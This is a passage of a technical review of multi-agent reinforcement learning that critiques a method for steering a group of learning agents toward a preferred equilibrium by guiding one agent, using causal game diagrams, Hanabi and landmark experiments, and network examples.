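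When two decisions rely on each other, the algorithm cannot solve one before the other. It treats all decisions linked in a cycle as one block, finds an equilibrium for the block with a standard game solver, and moves on to the next block. Koller and Milch tried this on a game in which landowners choose what to build as a road advances from north to south. Each landowner can see what stands immediately to the north but not what the neighbour across the road will build. These two neighbours' decisions form a cycle, so the algorithm solves one pair at a time, starting in the south. With three types of building and only four plots, a payoff table for the whole game would have more than 10²⁷ entries. The algorithm solved a game with 34 plots in about an hour and twenty minutes.

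Liu and colleagues liken this joint step to CTDE, in which agents share information during training, but the comparison is fairly loose. Koller and Milch's algorithm takes the whole game as input and can return any equilibrium of the block, so in the warehouse it could return (5,5) as easily as (9,9). CTDE methods learn from experience, and in cooperative tasks they try to raise the team's reward, which favors the better equilibrium.

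### Changes before and after the others choose

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced causal games, the models from which Liu and colleagues took the idea for PSI. Causal games are MAIDs whose arrows represent causes, and they can predict the effect of an intervention, a change made from outside the game.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention in a game. Agents know about a pre-policy intervention when they choose their policies and can adapt to it, so one calculates its effect by changing the game and then finding the equilibria. A post-policy intervention comes after agents have chosen their policies, and they do not adapt, so one finds the equilibria of the original game and then makes the change. A post-policy intervention therefore cannot move an equilibrium and can only change the outcome of policies chosen for the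 original game.

Their example is a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The only input to the firm's automated hiring system is whether the worker went to university. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, the worker never goes to university, gets the job and earns 5. In another, the worker always goes, because the system would hire a non-graduate at most 60% of the time, and earns 3.5 on average.

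Now suppose someone forces the worker to go to university, and the hiring system does not adjust its rule for this. If it hires all graduates, the worker earns 3.5 on average. But in the equilibrium where nobody goes to university, the system can have any rule for graduates, including one that rejects them all, and the worker's average could then fall to −1.5.

Suppose instead that a lottery with even odds determines whether the worker goes to university, and the firm knows this before it chooses its hiring rule. A degree then gives the firm no information about the worker, so its best rule is to hire everyone. The worker earns 5 minus an average of 0.75 for university, or 4.25. The original game has no equilibrium in which the worker follows the lottery's rule.

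The same distinction applies in the warehouse. If the companies are at (5,5) and the designer makes A optimise space after B has fixed its policy, the result is (3,6). If B knows about the change and can respond, the result is (9,9). A learning company falls between these cases because it discovers the change only through experience. An intervention that lasts throughout training therefore comes to work like a pre-policy one, while one made after training, when policies no longer change, is post-policy. In a larger group, an intervention can be pre-policy for some agents and post-policy for others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cases where each agent responds only to the interventions it can see.

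Even a pre-policy intervention may not remove the bad equilibrium. If the changed game has several equilibria, Hammond and colleagues' method returns the outcomes of all of them. In the matching game, for example, giving the targeted agent a bonus below 1 is a pre-policy intervention, but both matched outcomes remain equilibria.

Whether A's choice depends on B's is also affected by how the designer intervenes on A's rule. Hammond and colleagues add a node for each decision rule, with arrows from the other rules and the features of the game that it depends on. Fixing A's rule removes all the arrows into its node, but some may remain if the designer only changes how A chooses its rule. Liu and colleagues rename pre-policy intervention "pre-strategy intervention" and define it as giving the targeted agent's decision an additional input. This changes how A chooses its rule without fixing the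 rule, so it does not by itself stop A's choice from depending on B's.

### The argument about independent learners

Liu and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. In a group without outside guidance, the relevance graph has a cycle.
2. When there is a cycle, agents that optimise separately have no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.
3. Guiding one agent makes the graph acyclic.
4. Agents can solve an acyclic game one decision at a time, so independent learners should do better with guidance than without it.

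They call a game "solvable" when agents can process its decisions in this order. They also say that guiding every agent makes the graph acyclic, but claim that guiding only one achieves this with less intervention.

Step 4 is plausible even though independent learners do not take turns. Suppose B's decision relies on A's but A's does not rely on B's. A then faces a single-agent problem, which it can solve while B is still changing its behaviour. Once A has settled, B's environment stops changing and B can learn its best response. The agents' learning problems therefore become stationary in the same order in which Koller and Milch's algorithm would solve the decisions.

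Step 2 is right that a cycle in the relevance graph leaves that algorithm with nowhere to start, but a cycle is less of an obstacle for learners. In the warehouse, the belief learners settle at an equilibrium even though each company's decision relies on the other's, but it may be the worse equilibrium. Independent learners also matched joint methods in the StarCraft tasks of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. In other games, such as some zero-sum ones, learners can loop without ever settling. All of these outcomes can occur when the graph has a cycle, so knowing that it has one does little to predict how well independent learners will do.

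Steering requires the other agents' decisions to depend on the targeted agent's, since otherwise nothing the targeted agent does would give them a reason to change. Guidance has to remove only the dependence of the targeted agent's decision on theirs, and step 3 holds only if it does.

### Two agents with a shared reward

In the smallest test of step 3, two agents each act once, simultaneously, and share a task reward that depends on both actions. To check whether the targeted agent's decision relies on the other's, we add a node for the other agent's rule. A path leads from this node through the other agent's action to the reward. The targeted agent does not know that action, so the path is active and the targeted agent's decision relies on the other's. Swapping the agents gives the same result, so the graph has a cycle. Koller and Milch include this case among their small examples and reach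 the same conclusion.

PSI gives the targeted agent an extra input, but the path from the other agent's rule to the reward doesn't pass through that input, so the path is still active. An extra reward for the targeted agent doesn't block the path either, because it adds a utility node and leaves the shared one in place. The graph still has its cycle by the definition that Liu and colleagues use.

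An input that revealed the other agent's upcoming action to the targeted agent would block the path, but the other agent would then in effect be moving first. The cycle also remains under global guidance, where both agents receive a common signal, because each agent's reward still depends on both actions.

Fixing the targeted agent's policy removes the cycle, because its decision becomes a chance node and the other agent is left with an ordinary optimisation problem. According to Koller and Milch, a cycle between agents that move simultaneously also disappears if one agent's utility does not depend on the other's action.

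Giving each company in the original warehouse game the sum of the two payoffs shows the difference between these changes. The good outcome is then worth 18 to each company, the bad one 10 and a mismatch 9, so the switching threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

| Change to company A | Does A rely on B? | Does B rely on A? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| An extra input | Yes | Yes |
| A bonus below 1 for optimising space | Yes | Yes |
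| A bonus above 1 for optimising space | No, though the graph still has the arrow | Yes |
| A reward for its own action only, in place of the shared one | No | Yes |
| A fixed policy | A has nothing left to decide | B responds to a fixed rule |

The case in the fourth row partly solves Liu and colleagues' problem. As in the matching game, a bonus above 1 lets A choose its action without knowing anything about B, and B can then choose its own. This is close to their warehouse example, which assumes guidance strong enough to make optimising space A's best choice. But whether the bonus is large enough depends on the payoffs, and the relevance graph is the same for a bonus of 0.5 as for one of 1.5.

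With more than two agents, fixing one agent's policy may not be enough to steer the group to the preferred equilibrium. If a third company, C, shares the reward, B's and C's decisions depend on each other even after A's policy is fixed. That cycle could still have a good and a bad equilibrium.

### The arrow that has to be missing

How, then, do Liu and colleagues get acyclic graphs? In their description of a group without guidance, the other agent's decision affects a signal, meaning a pattern of behaviour, and the signal affects the targeted agent's utility. Under targeted intervention, the signal comes from the designer instead. This cuts one route from the other agent's decision to the targeted agent's utility. For the one-shot diagram to be acyclic, there must be no second route, so it has to leave out any direct arrow from the other agent's action to the targeted agent's utility. (Leaving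 out the arrow in the opposite direction would also remove the cycle, but then the other agent would have no reason to follow.)

Their reward formula requires the missing arrow. They define the targeted agent's utility as the task reward plus the reward for the additional goal, and every other agent's utility as the task reward alone. The task reward depends on all the agents' actions, so the other agent's action affects what the targeted agent receives.

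In a game with several steps, agents' decisions can also depend on each other through the state of the environment, because the next state depends on everyone's actions and affects everyone's later rewards. Even if each immediate reward depended on only one agent's action, the targeted agent would still need to know how the others were likely to act now to predict its own later rewards. An acyclic graph for such a game therefore has to leave out this dependence as well. Both kinds of dependence are present in one of Liu and colleagues' test environments, where agents must spread out over several landmarks without colliding.

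Their diagrams for these longer games also contain arrows from each agent's individual utility to a team utility, although their definition of a MAID does not allow utility nodes to have outgoing arrows. The s-reachability test checks only the deciding agent's own utility nodes, so if the shared reward appears only in a team node that belongs to no agent, the test will not detect a dependence that runs through it.

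Their other test environment is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. The cycle can remain even though the players take turns. Koller and Milch show this with a simple betting game, where a player who sees a bet must also know the opponent's betting rule to infer anything about the hidden card. In Hanabi, what a player can infer from a hint depends on the partner's rule for giving hints, while the best hint depends on how the partner will respond. Giving one player an extra input leaves both dependences in place, whereas fixing that player's convention would remove one of them.

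Liu and colleagues defend their diagrams by citing earlier work which found that agents who each maximise an equal share of a team reward in effect maximise the whole reward. They conclude that an individual utility node can represent an agent's share. But a share depends on the same actions as the whole reward. If each company in the summed warehouse game received half the total, the outcomes would be worth 9, 5 and 4.5 to each, and the switching threshold would still be 0.1.

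The arrow would be unnecessary if the team reward were a sum of parts that each depended on only one agent's action. But then no agent would need to know another's rule even without guidance, and the first step of the argument would fail. The task reward is the same before and after the intervention, so any cycle it causes in the unguided group also exists in the guided one.

They also say that their implementation keeps the game solvable because the extra reward belongs only to the targeted agent, which can observe it while learning. The extra reward therefore creates no new dependence between the agents, but the dependence that comes from the task reward remains. One limitation they list is the assumption that the diagram is complete or that the designer can model it precisely.

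Liu and colleagues suggest in a footnote, as future work, that the targeted agent could learn independently and the other agents could then learn together under centralised training. Joint training would deal with any cycle of dependence among the other agents, but the targeted agent would still have to learn its policy before the others had settled on theirs. It could do so reliably only if its best policy did not depend on theirs.

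## Pre-strategy intervention: guiding one agent with a learned signal

A bonus can steer a pair of agents even when each agent's best choice depends on the other's, as in the matching game. Pre-strategy intervention (PSI), which Liu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, gives the targeted agent both a bonus and an extra input. A small neural network produces the input, and the agent trains this network along with the rest of its policy. The formal definition of PSI covers only the input, but every version they tested also includes the bonus.

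### An extra input to one decision

PSI starts from a MAID and adds a node with an arrow into the targeted agent's decision. Liu and colleagues call it the pre-decision node. The agent knows the node's value when it acts. A pre-strategy determines this value, and a rule called the pre-policy chooses the pre-strategy:

pre-policy: (what the agent observes, guidance signal) → probability of each pre-strategy

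The guidance signal represents the designer's additional goal, such as following a human convention in a card game. The designer wants the group to achieve this goal as well as the task, so the total utility is

U_tot = U_task + U_sec

where U_task is the task reward and U_sec is the reward for the secondary goal.

In the warehouse, the pre-decision node could show company A a message to optimise space. Company B never sees the message, so it responds only to what A does. Liu and colleagues suggest that the input could raise A's estimate of what it earns by optimising space until A prefers that action. If A is a Q-learner and its rewards stay the same, the increase will not last. Each time A optimises space alone in the harder game, it receives 0, and the update moves its estimate towards 0 whatever the message was. A needs a reason to act on the message, which in the experiments is the bonus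 for the secondary goal.

### The causal-effect formula

The paper measures an intervention by how much it raises the probability that the group achieves the best possible total utility, u*:

causal effect = P_I(U_tot = u*) − P_U(U_tot = u*)

P_I is the probability with the intervention and P_U the probability without it. Each is a sum over the equilibria that the group might reach (or an integral, if there are infinitely many):

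P(U_tot = u*) = Σ P(U_tot = u* | σ) × P(σ)

Here σ is one equilibrium, and P(σ) is the probability that the group ends up there. The other factor, P(U_tot = u* | σ), is the probability that the agents earn u* when they play σ. It can be below 1 if luck matters, as in a card game. The sum for P_U covers all the equilibria of the original game, while the sum for P_I covers the smaller set that remains after the intervention, which still includes the preferred equilibrium.

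In the matching game, suppose the designer gives the targeted agent a bonus of 0.4 for playing A. The probabilities below come from the earlier calculation with belief learners and exclude the unstable equilibrium in which the agents randomise.

| | (A,A) | (B,B) |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility (task reward of 1, plus any bonus) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Probability of earning u* = 1.4 there | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of ending there without the bonus | 0.50 | 0.50 |
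| Probability of ending there with the bonus | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The causal effect is 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24. A bonus above 1 would remove (B,B) and raise the effect to 0.50, the most any intervention could achieve here.

The values of P(σ) in this example come from the basins of attraction, which depend on how the agents learn. The formula doesn't model learning, so a designer who doesn't know these probabilities has to train the group many times to estimate them.

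The example also doesn't quite fit the definition, because a bonus of 0.4 leaves both matched equilibria in place instead of producing a smaller set. For training, Liu and colleagues use a version that avoids this problem. It sums over all combinations of policies, whether or not they are equilibria, and lets the intervention change how likely each one is:

P(U_tot = u* | do(σ_pre)) = Σ P(U_tot = u* | σ) × P(σ | do(σ_pre))

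In causal inference, "do" marks a variable that an outsider sets, here the pre-strategy σ_pre. The formula omits P_U because P_U is the same for every intervention. The paper then uses Bayes' rule to turn each term into the probability that the agents were playing σ, given that they earned u*. It concludes that ordinary MARL algorithms can optimise this objective.

But ordinary MARL algorithms maximise average reward, which can lead to a different policy. In Hanabi, the best possible score is 25. Suppose a reckless pair scores 25 in a tenth of its games and 0 in the rest, while a steady pair always scores 24. The reckless pair ranks higher under the formula because the steady one never reaches 25. But the steady pair averages 24 to the reckless pair's 2.5, and most designers would prefer it. In tasks with continuous rewards, such as moving close to a landmark, the probability of earning one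 exact value can be zero for every policy. The experiments report average returns and don't estimate the causal effect.

### What Proposition 3.4 proves

One of the two claims in Proposition 3.4, the paper's main theorem about PSI, is that some pre-strategy intervention on an agent does not lower the probability of u*. The proof is that the designer can choose to do nothing, which leaves the probability unchanged. The claim therefore holds in every game, including those where no intervention can raise the probability.

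The other claim is that some intervention maximises the causal effect. Let f(x) be the probability of u* when the designer uses pre-strategy x. The proof makes two assumptions. The set of possible pre-strategies must be compact, which for a set described by finitely many numbers means that it is bounded and includes its own boundary. The function f must be upper semicontinuous, which means that it may jump, but its value at the jump is never below the values it approaches from nearby. The argument is then the standard proof of the extreme value theorem:

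1. f has a least upper bound, γ. (The paper proves this separately, but a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.)
2. Take a sequence of pre-strategies for which f gets closer and closer to γ.
3. Because the set is compact, part of this sequence converges to some pre-strategy x̄ in the set.
4. Because f is upper semicontinuous, f(x̄) is at least γ. It can't be more, so x̄ is a best intervention.

The harder warehouse game shows why the assumption about jumps matters. Suppose the designer sets the probability u that company A optimises space, and company B best-responds by optimising space when u is above 0.625. The probability of (9,9) is then u, so the best choice is u = 1. Now suppose the designer instead wants A to prioritise speed while B optimises space. Above 0.625, the probability of this outcome is 1 − u, which rises towards 0.375 as u falls towards 0.625. Below 0.625, B switches to speed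 and the probability drops to 0. At exactly 0.625, B is indifferent. If it optimises space there, 0.625 is the best intervention. If it chooses speed, no best intervention exists, because the designer can always do slightly better by moving u closer to 0.625.

Liu and colleagues use Rock-Paper-Scissors to defend the assumption that f is upper semicontinuous. If one player plays rock slightly less than a third of the time, the other's probability of playing paper jumps to 0. The example shows that f can be discontinuous, but upper semicontinuity also requires f to take the higher value at the jump, which depends on what agents do when they are indifferent.

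The best intervention may still achieve nothing. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no input to one agent gives the other a reason to cooperate. If the designer wants mutual cooperation, every intervention therefore has a causal effect of 0, and none is better than doing nothing. The proposition also holds for whichever agent the designer picks, so it doesn't help the designer decide which agent to pick. Nor does it show that training will find the best intervention. The paper's list of contributions nevertheless includes the claim that PSI can provably reach an outcome that satisfies both goals. Proving that would require a further argument about how the other agents respond.

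### How the targeted agent uses the signal

Liu and colleagues built PSI on JaxMARL, a library of MARL algorithms and environments. At each time step, three networks process information for the targeted agent:

- An ordinary network processes the agent's observation.
- A graph network looks for relations between the things in the observation, such as agents and landmarks. It gives each pair of features a link of some strength, passes information along the links and averages the results. The designer can also set the links by hand.
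- The guidance module, which implements the pre-policy, takes the observation and the intrinsic reward from the previous step.

Each network produces a list of numbers, and the agent joins the lists and uses them to estimate how good its options are. In Hanabi with a Q-learning algorithm, the guidance module has layers of 512 units and adds 128 numbers. In one version of the landmark task, it has 64 units and adds 16 numbers.

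The guidance signal is therefore just the agent's most recent intrinsic reward. In the landmark task, it indicates how far the agent was from its target. In Hanabi, it shows whether the agent's last move broke the convention.

The paper presents the graph network as an application of the relevance graph, but the two have little in common. The graph network's nodes are features of one agent's observation, whereas the relevance graph's nodes are different agents' decisions. Nothing in the training makes the links between features match the strategic dependence between decisions.

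How the guidance affects behaviour depends on the base algorithm, the existing MARL method to which the designer adds PSI. A Q-learner picks actions by their estimated values, so changing those estimates can change its actions. Actor-critic methods have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how well things are going and helps to train the actor. In these methods, according to the paper, the guidance goes to the critic. If it does not also go to the actor, the agent acts without receiving the guidance, and the arrow from the pre-decision node to the decision is missing.

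Training adjusts all the networks together to increase the task reward plus the intrinsic reward. The formula for total utility weights the two equally, but the training settings list an "intrinsic reward ratio", presumably the weight on the intrinsic reward. This ratio is 0.2 or 0.6 in the landmark task and between 0.02 and 0.035 in Hanabi.

Many MARL programs save time by having all agents use a single network, called parameter sharing. PSI gives each agent its own network, so what the targeted agent learns doesn't directly change the others.

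### Where the bonus goes when agents pool their rewards

Separate networks do not guarantee that the bonus affects only the targeted agent's learning. Several of the base algorithms train all the agents on one pooled reward. The simplest is VDN (value decomposition networks), which estimates the value of a joint action as the sum of the agents' individual estimates. In a one-step game with two agents, it calculates a single error,

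error = r − [Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂)]

where r is the pooled reward, and moves both agents' estimates to reduce it.

Suppose all estimates in the matching game start at 0, the targeted agent plays A and receives a bonus of 0.4, and the other agent plays B. The task reward is 0. An independent learner in the other agent's place would leave its estimate for B at 0. If the pooled reward includes the bonus, the error is 0.4, and the other agent's estimate for B rises even though B was the wrong choice.

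In this game the distortion evens out over time because the bonus doesn't depend on what the other agent does. In larger games it may depend on other agents' actions. For example, a teammate can help the targeted agent reach its landmark by keeping out of the way, and a pooled bonus would reward the teammate for doing so. The designer would then have changed every agent's reward, which is closer to global guidance.

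Liu and colleagues describe the arrangement in two ways. In one appendix, only the targeted agent receives the secondary reward. In another, the combined reward guides "the learning of the entire system", which they justify by noting that many MARL methods use a shared team reward. The README in their public code lists the commands for running each algorithm but doesn't specify which agents' updates include the secondary reward.

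| Base algorithm | Test environment | How agents learn | Could the bonus reach the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Landmarks | Independent Q-learning | Only if the program adds it to everyone's reward |
| VDN | Landmarks | Q-learning on the sum of the agents' values | Yes |
| QMIX | Landmarks | Q-learning on a learned combination of the agents' values | Yes |
| PQN-IQL | Hanabi | Independent Q-learning | Only if the program adds it to everyone's reward |
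| PQN-VDN | Hanabi | Q-learning on the sum of the agents' values | Yes |
| IPPO | Hanabi | Independent actor-critic | Only if the program adds it to everyone's reward |
| MAPPO | Hanabi | Actor-critic with a central critic during training | Yes |

The independent algorithms therefore give the clearest evidence about steering through one agent.

### Three agents and three landmarks

The simpler test uses the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), where three agents move around a plane at the same time and have to cover three landmarks without colliding. There are six ways to assign the agents to the landmarks, and the agents have to settle on the same one. If the other two agents can rely on the targeted agent to go to a particular landmark, two assignments remain. Guidance then makes coordination easier, but the other two still have to divide the remaining landmarks between themselves.

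Liu and colleagues tried two secondary goals. In both, the intrinsic reward is the negative of the targeted agent's distance from a target landmark, so the reward rises as the agent gets closer.

With the fixed goal, the target is always the first landmark in the observation, wherever it is. With the other goal, the target is the landmark farthest from the two teammates, measured by its distance from the nearer one. Suppose three landmarks are 1 and 5, 3 and 4, and 2 and 6 units away from the two teammates. The nearer distances are 1, 3 and 2, so the target is the second landmark.

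PSI outperformed unguided agents with separate networks on both the task reward and the intrinsic reward. Independent Q-learners with PSI did about as well on the task as unguided agents trained with VDN. This is the paper's main support for the claim that guiding one agent can make up for the lack of joint training.

The fixed goal tests steering better than the farthest-landmark goal, because the task doesn't require a particular agent to visit a particular landmark and the unguided agents showed no tendency to do so. Following the rule can even make the targeted agent travel farther than necessary. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to predictability, since teammates can plan around an agent that always favours the same landmark. Going to the farthest landmark, by contrast, is already a good way to do the task, and unguided agents did it more and more as they learned, without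 any bonus, so this goal partly duplicates the task reward.

The results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, shown as learning curves with 95% confidence intervals. The paper does not tabulate final scores. Five runs may be enough to compare average scores when the difference is large, but they are too few to estimate how often a group reaches an equilibrium. A method that succeeds in 80% of runs would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding in all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Babes and colleagues ran each pairing 1,000 times, although their games were far simpler. A run of the landmark task takes about five minutes, so 200 runs would take less than a day on one machine.

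### Two conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a harder test because players depend on conventions to interpret each other's moves. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. Hints use up tokens, which the team regains by discarding. There is only one 5 of each colour, so discarding a 5 makes the maximum score impossible.

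In the main experiments, two players learn together, and one of them receives an intrinsic reward for following a convention. "5 Save" means telling a teammate about a 5 before the teammate discards it by accident. "The Chop" means always discarding the newest card that has not received a hint, so that teammates know which card will go next. The exact reward rules are as follows:

| Convention | What the targeted agent does | Intrinsic reward |
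|---|---|---|
| 5 Save, when a teammate holds a 5 with no hint | Hints at rank 5 or at the colour of that 5 | 0 |
| | Gives any other hint | −1 |
| | Plays or discards a card | 0 |
| 5 Save, at any other time | Anything | 0 |
| The Chop | Discards its newest card without a hint | 0 |
| | Discards a different card when it has one without a hint | −2 |
| | Discards when all its cards have hints | −1 |
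| | Plays a card or gives a hint | 0 |

Both rules contain only penalties, and the agent can avoid them without following the convention. Under 5 Save, an agent that never gives hints gets a perfect intrinsic return of 0, even if its teammate throws away every 5. An agent that never discards gets the same return under The Chop. The task reward discourages both behaviors, because a team needs hints to play safely and discards to make more hints available. But if a teammate holds a 5 that no one has hinted, the targeted agent can still discard one of its own cards without penalty and leave the 5 at risk.

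The penalties are also tiny. The intrinsic reward ratio for the Q-learning algorithms is 0.02, so if the program multiplies the penalties by it, an agent loses 0.02 points for each wrong hint. An agent that gave twenty wrong hints in a game would lose 0.4 points, less than the value of one card. Like the small bonus in the matching game, penalties of this size can help the pair choose between conventions that work equally well. But if the pair has already settled on another convention and would lose a card per game if one player switched alone, saving 0.4 points would not make that player switch. The intrinsic reward must therefore have most of its influence early in training, before the players depend on another convention.

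### Results in Hanabi

Each run lasted a billion time steps and took about an hour. With 5 Save, guided agents had higher task scores and intrinsic returns than unguided ones. Independent learners with PSI matched or beat unguided teams that used centralised training.

With The Chop, PSI again outperformed unguided agents with separate networks on both measures, though the difference was smaller with IPPO. According to the relevance-graph argument, guidance should help independent algorithms most, and IPPO is one of only two in the Hanabi tests. The paper gives no explanation for the smaller difference. The effect could be weaker if the guidance reaches only the critic, but MAPPO also has a critic, and the paper doesn't report the same problem there.

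The advantage is also smaller over unguided agents that share a network. PSI was only comparable to such teams in the farthest-landmark task, and often only comparable to them with The Chop. This doesn't count against PSI in its intended setting, where the designer can reach just one agent and so cannot make the group share a network. But a designer who trains the whole team could often do as well with a shared network, without choosing a secondary goal or a targeted agent.

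Liu and colleagues also tested PSI with four players, where the targeted agent has to influence three others. The guided team scored significantly higher than the unguided one. This is their best evidence that the method works in larger groups, but they ran this test only with PQN-VDN, which pools the players' rewards. If the pooled reward included the bonus, all four players were learning from it.

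### What the guidance module adds

Liu and colleagues removed the module and kept the bonus to separate their effects. The targeted agent still achieved a high intrinsic return, and the team still outperformed an unguided team on the task. Adding the module back raised the task score further but barely affected whether the agent pursued the secondary goal.

This suggests that most of the steering comes from the bonus. It also makes PSI look more like existing methods, since giving an agent an intrinsic reward is common practice. In discussing related work, Liu and colleagues say their contribution is the causal analysis behind the signal, not the intrinsic reward. In the experiments, however, they chose the landmarks, the conventions and the targeted agent using knowledge of the tasks rather than a calculation from the MAID.

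They think the module helps the targeted agent pursue the secondary goal without neglecting the task. That is possible, because an agent that knows its last intrinsic reward can tell when it has done enough for the secondary goal and return to the task. But the module also makes the agent's network larger, which alone could improve its play. One could check by keeping the module and feeding it a constant in place of the intrinsic reward. If the task score stayed the same, the signal would not be what helped. The paper doesn't report this test. It also doesn't report a test with the module but no bonus, which would show whether an input can steer the group by itself.

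The comparison with unguided agents raises a similar doubt, because it is unclear whether they have the graph network. The paper calls these agents unmodified, but it also says they differ from PSI only in lacking the guidance module and the extra reward, which would mean they have the network. If they don't, part of PSI's lead over them may come from the network.

### Compliance is not an equilibrium

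Liu and colleagues treat each human convention as a preferred Nash equilibrium. They take the high, stable intrinsic return in the 5 Save experiment as strong evidence that the players converged to that equilibrium. But the intrinsic return depends only on the targeted agent's own moves. It measures whether that agent gives the right hints, but doesn't measure whether the partner interprets them correctly, which a convention also requires.

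In the harder warehouse game, company A would optimise space every time if its bonus were large enough. If company B still prioritised speed, A would comply perfectly, but the outcome would be (0,6), which is not an equilibrium. Rewarding the targeted agent for complying should produce high compliance whatever the other agents do.

The task scores are better evidence that the partner adapted. Teams with the bonus alone, and no guidance module, scored higher than unguided teams. If the partner had ignored the convention, the bonus would have restricted the targeted agent's moves with no obvious benefit to the team, so the partner probably learned to use the more predictable behaviour. However, many pairs of policies could produce the same improvement, and some of them may not be equilibria.

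The paper also notes that unguided players had low intrinsic returns, and infers that they had failed to establish a convention and were probably stuck in a worse equilibrium. Their lower task scores suggest that they coordinated less well. But the intrinsic reward only measures whether players follow one particular convention, so players who consistently used a different one could also have a low return.

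A direct test of whether the trained policies are an equilibrium would hold one player's policy fixed and train a new policy for the other from scratch. If the pair averaged 20 points before and 21 afterwards, the second player could gain by deviating, so the original policies were not an equilibrium. The tester would then repeat this with the roles reversed, counting the bonus as part of the targeted agent's reward. Training can miss a better policy, so failing to find one would support the equilibrium claim without proving it. The paper reports no such test. It also doesn't report how often the partner discards a 5 after receiving a hint about it, which would be a simple check of whether the partner has learned its side of 5 Save.

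## When one agent is enough

A committed agent with a single best-responding partner can reach (9,9) in either warehouse game if it optimises space for long enough. A third company can prevent this, because companies B and C respond to each other as well as to company A. In a larger group, one agent is enough only if it can set off a chain in which each agent that switches gives the next a reason to switch.

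### Putting the others in order

Suppose each agent either cooperates or doesn't, and cooperating never becomes less attractive when more of the others cooperate. Economists say such games have strategic complements. The warehouse games and the Stag Hunt are examples. The group starts at the bad equilibrium. The designer commits one agent to cooperating, by fixing its policy or by giving it a bonus so large that it cooperates whatever it expects the others to do. The other agents take turns playing their best responses.

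The whole group ends up cooperating exactly when the designer can list the other agents in a suitable order. Each agent on the list must prefer to cooperate once the committed agent and everyone earlier on the list are cooperating. (An indifferent agent counts as willing.)

If such a list exists, the first agent on it switches at its next turn, the second switches by its next turn after that, and so on. No agent switches back, because the first to do so would need the number of cooperators to have fallen already, and that number falls only when an agent switches back.

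If no such list exists, the designer can still start one and keep adding any agent that would now cooperate. Eventually no more agents can be added, and those left would not cooperate even if everyone on the list did. None of them will switch first, so they all stay with the bad action.

This procedure is also a practical test. The designer needs the payoffs but no model of how the agents learn, and can add willing agents in any order because adding one never makes another less willing.

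Whether one agent is enough depends on how the other agents' requirements are spread out, and their average can be misleading. Suppose one committed agent faces four others, and everyone meets everyone. If the four need to see 1, 2, 3 and 4 cooperators respectively, they all follow. If each needs to see 2, none follows, even though their average requirement is lower. The first group is also fragile. If the agent that needs 2 cooperators needed 3 instead, only the agent that needs 1 would follow.

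### Five agents on a network

In a network game, each agent chooses one action and plays it against all its neighbours. The share of its neighbours that cooperate replaces p from the two-player game, so the agent cooperates when that share is at least p*.

In a star network, one central agent is linked to four leaves, which have no other links. If the centre commits, every leaf sees all of its neighbours cooperating and switches for any p* below 1. If a leaf commits instead, the centre sees one cooperator among its four neighbours and switches only if p* is at most 0.25.

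In a fully connected group of five with one committed agent, each of the others sees one cooperator among its four neighbors, so one committed agent is enough only if p* is at most 0.25. The first switch is the hardest, because after it the remaining agents see two cooperators, then three, then four.

On a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so a committed agent makes up half of what each of its neighbours sees. If p* is at most 0.5, it converts them, and they convert the next agents in the same way.

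The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that converts a group of five.

| Network | Original warehouse (p* = 0.4) | Harder warehouse (p* = 0.625) | Stag Hunt, hunting alone pays −2 (p* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, including the centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Star, leaves only | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ring | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fully connected | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In a fully connected group of N agents, one agent is enough only if p* is at most 1/(N − 1). For three companies the limit is 0.5, so company A can convert both of the others in the original warehouse game but not in the harder one. This matches the earlier calculation for gradual learners. For ten companies the limit is 0.11.

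A ring has no such limit on its size, although a large one takes a long time to convert. Suppose each company in the original warehouse game estimates the share of its neighbours that optimise space, starting from zero and moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards the observed share each round. If one of its two neighbours optimises space, its estimate passes 0.4 after 16 rounds. A ring of five therefore takes 32 rounds to convert, and a ring of 101 takes 800. The committed company loses 2 per round for only the first 16 rounds, until its neighbours join it.

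All of this assumes that the committed agent influences the others only by cooperating. It would have more power if it could also punish them. In a fully connected group of five playing the harder warehouse game, a company with one cooperator among the other four loses 3 per round by optimising space. If the committed company could fine each of the others more than 3 per round for prioritising speed, they would all switch. They would then have no reason to go back, because optimising space is worth 3 more than speed when everyone does it. Similarly, one envious agent in five kept its group from using up the apples in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest experiment.

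### The weak-link game

In some games, one agent can't improve the outcome at any payoff. In the weak-link game, which Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested, each of five agents chooses an effort level e from 0 to 5 and receives

A × (lowest effort in the group) − e

where the multiplier A is greater than 1. Any outcome in which all the agents choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and the best one is where they all choose 5.

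Suppose everyone chooses 0 and the designer commits one agent to 5. If another agent raises its effort, the lowest effort is still 0 because the other three agents still choose 0. The extra effort would only reduce that agent's payoff, so no agent has a reason to raise its effort. The same is true with two or three committed agents. The fifth agent determines the lowest effort only when the other four have committed to 5, and its payoff then rises by A − 1 for each unit of effort it adds. The designer therefore has to commit all the agents but one.

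One agent is always enough to move the group in the other direction, toward lower effort. If the group is at 5 and one agent commits to 0, effort is worthless to the other four, so their best response is 0.

A committed agent can still help if the others have not yet settled. Suppose an agent faces four others that choose their effort levels at random. It benefits from raising its effort from 4 to 5 only if all four choose 5, which has a probability of 1 in 1,296, so A must exceed 1,296 for the last unit of effort to be worthwhile. If one of the four has committed to 5, A must exceed only 216. For the first unit of effort, A must exceed only 2.1 without a committed agent and 1.7 with one. Learners that start at random therefore have a reason to make a little effort but almost never to make the maximum.

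### Prosocial agents in the same games

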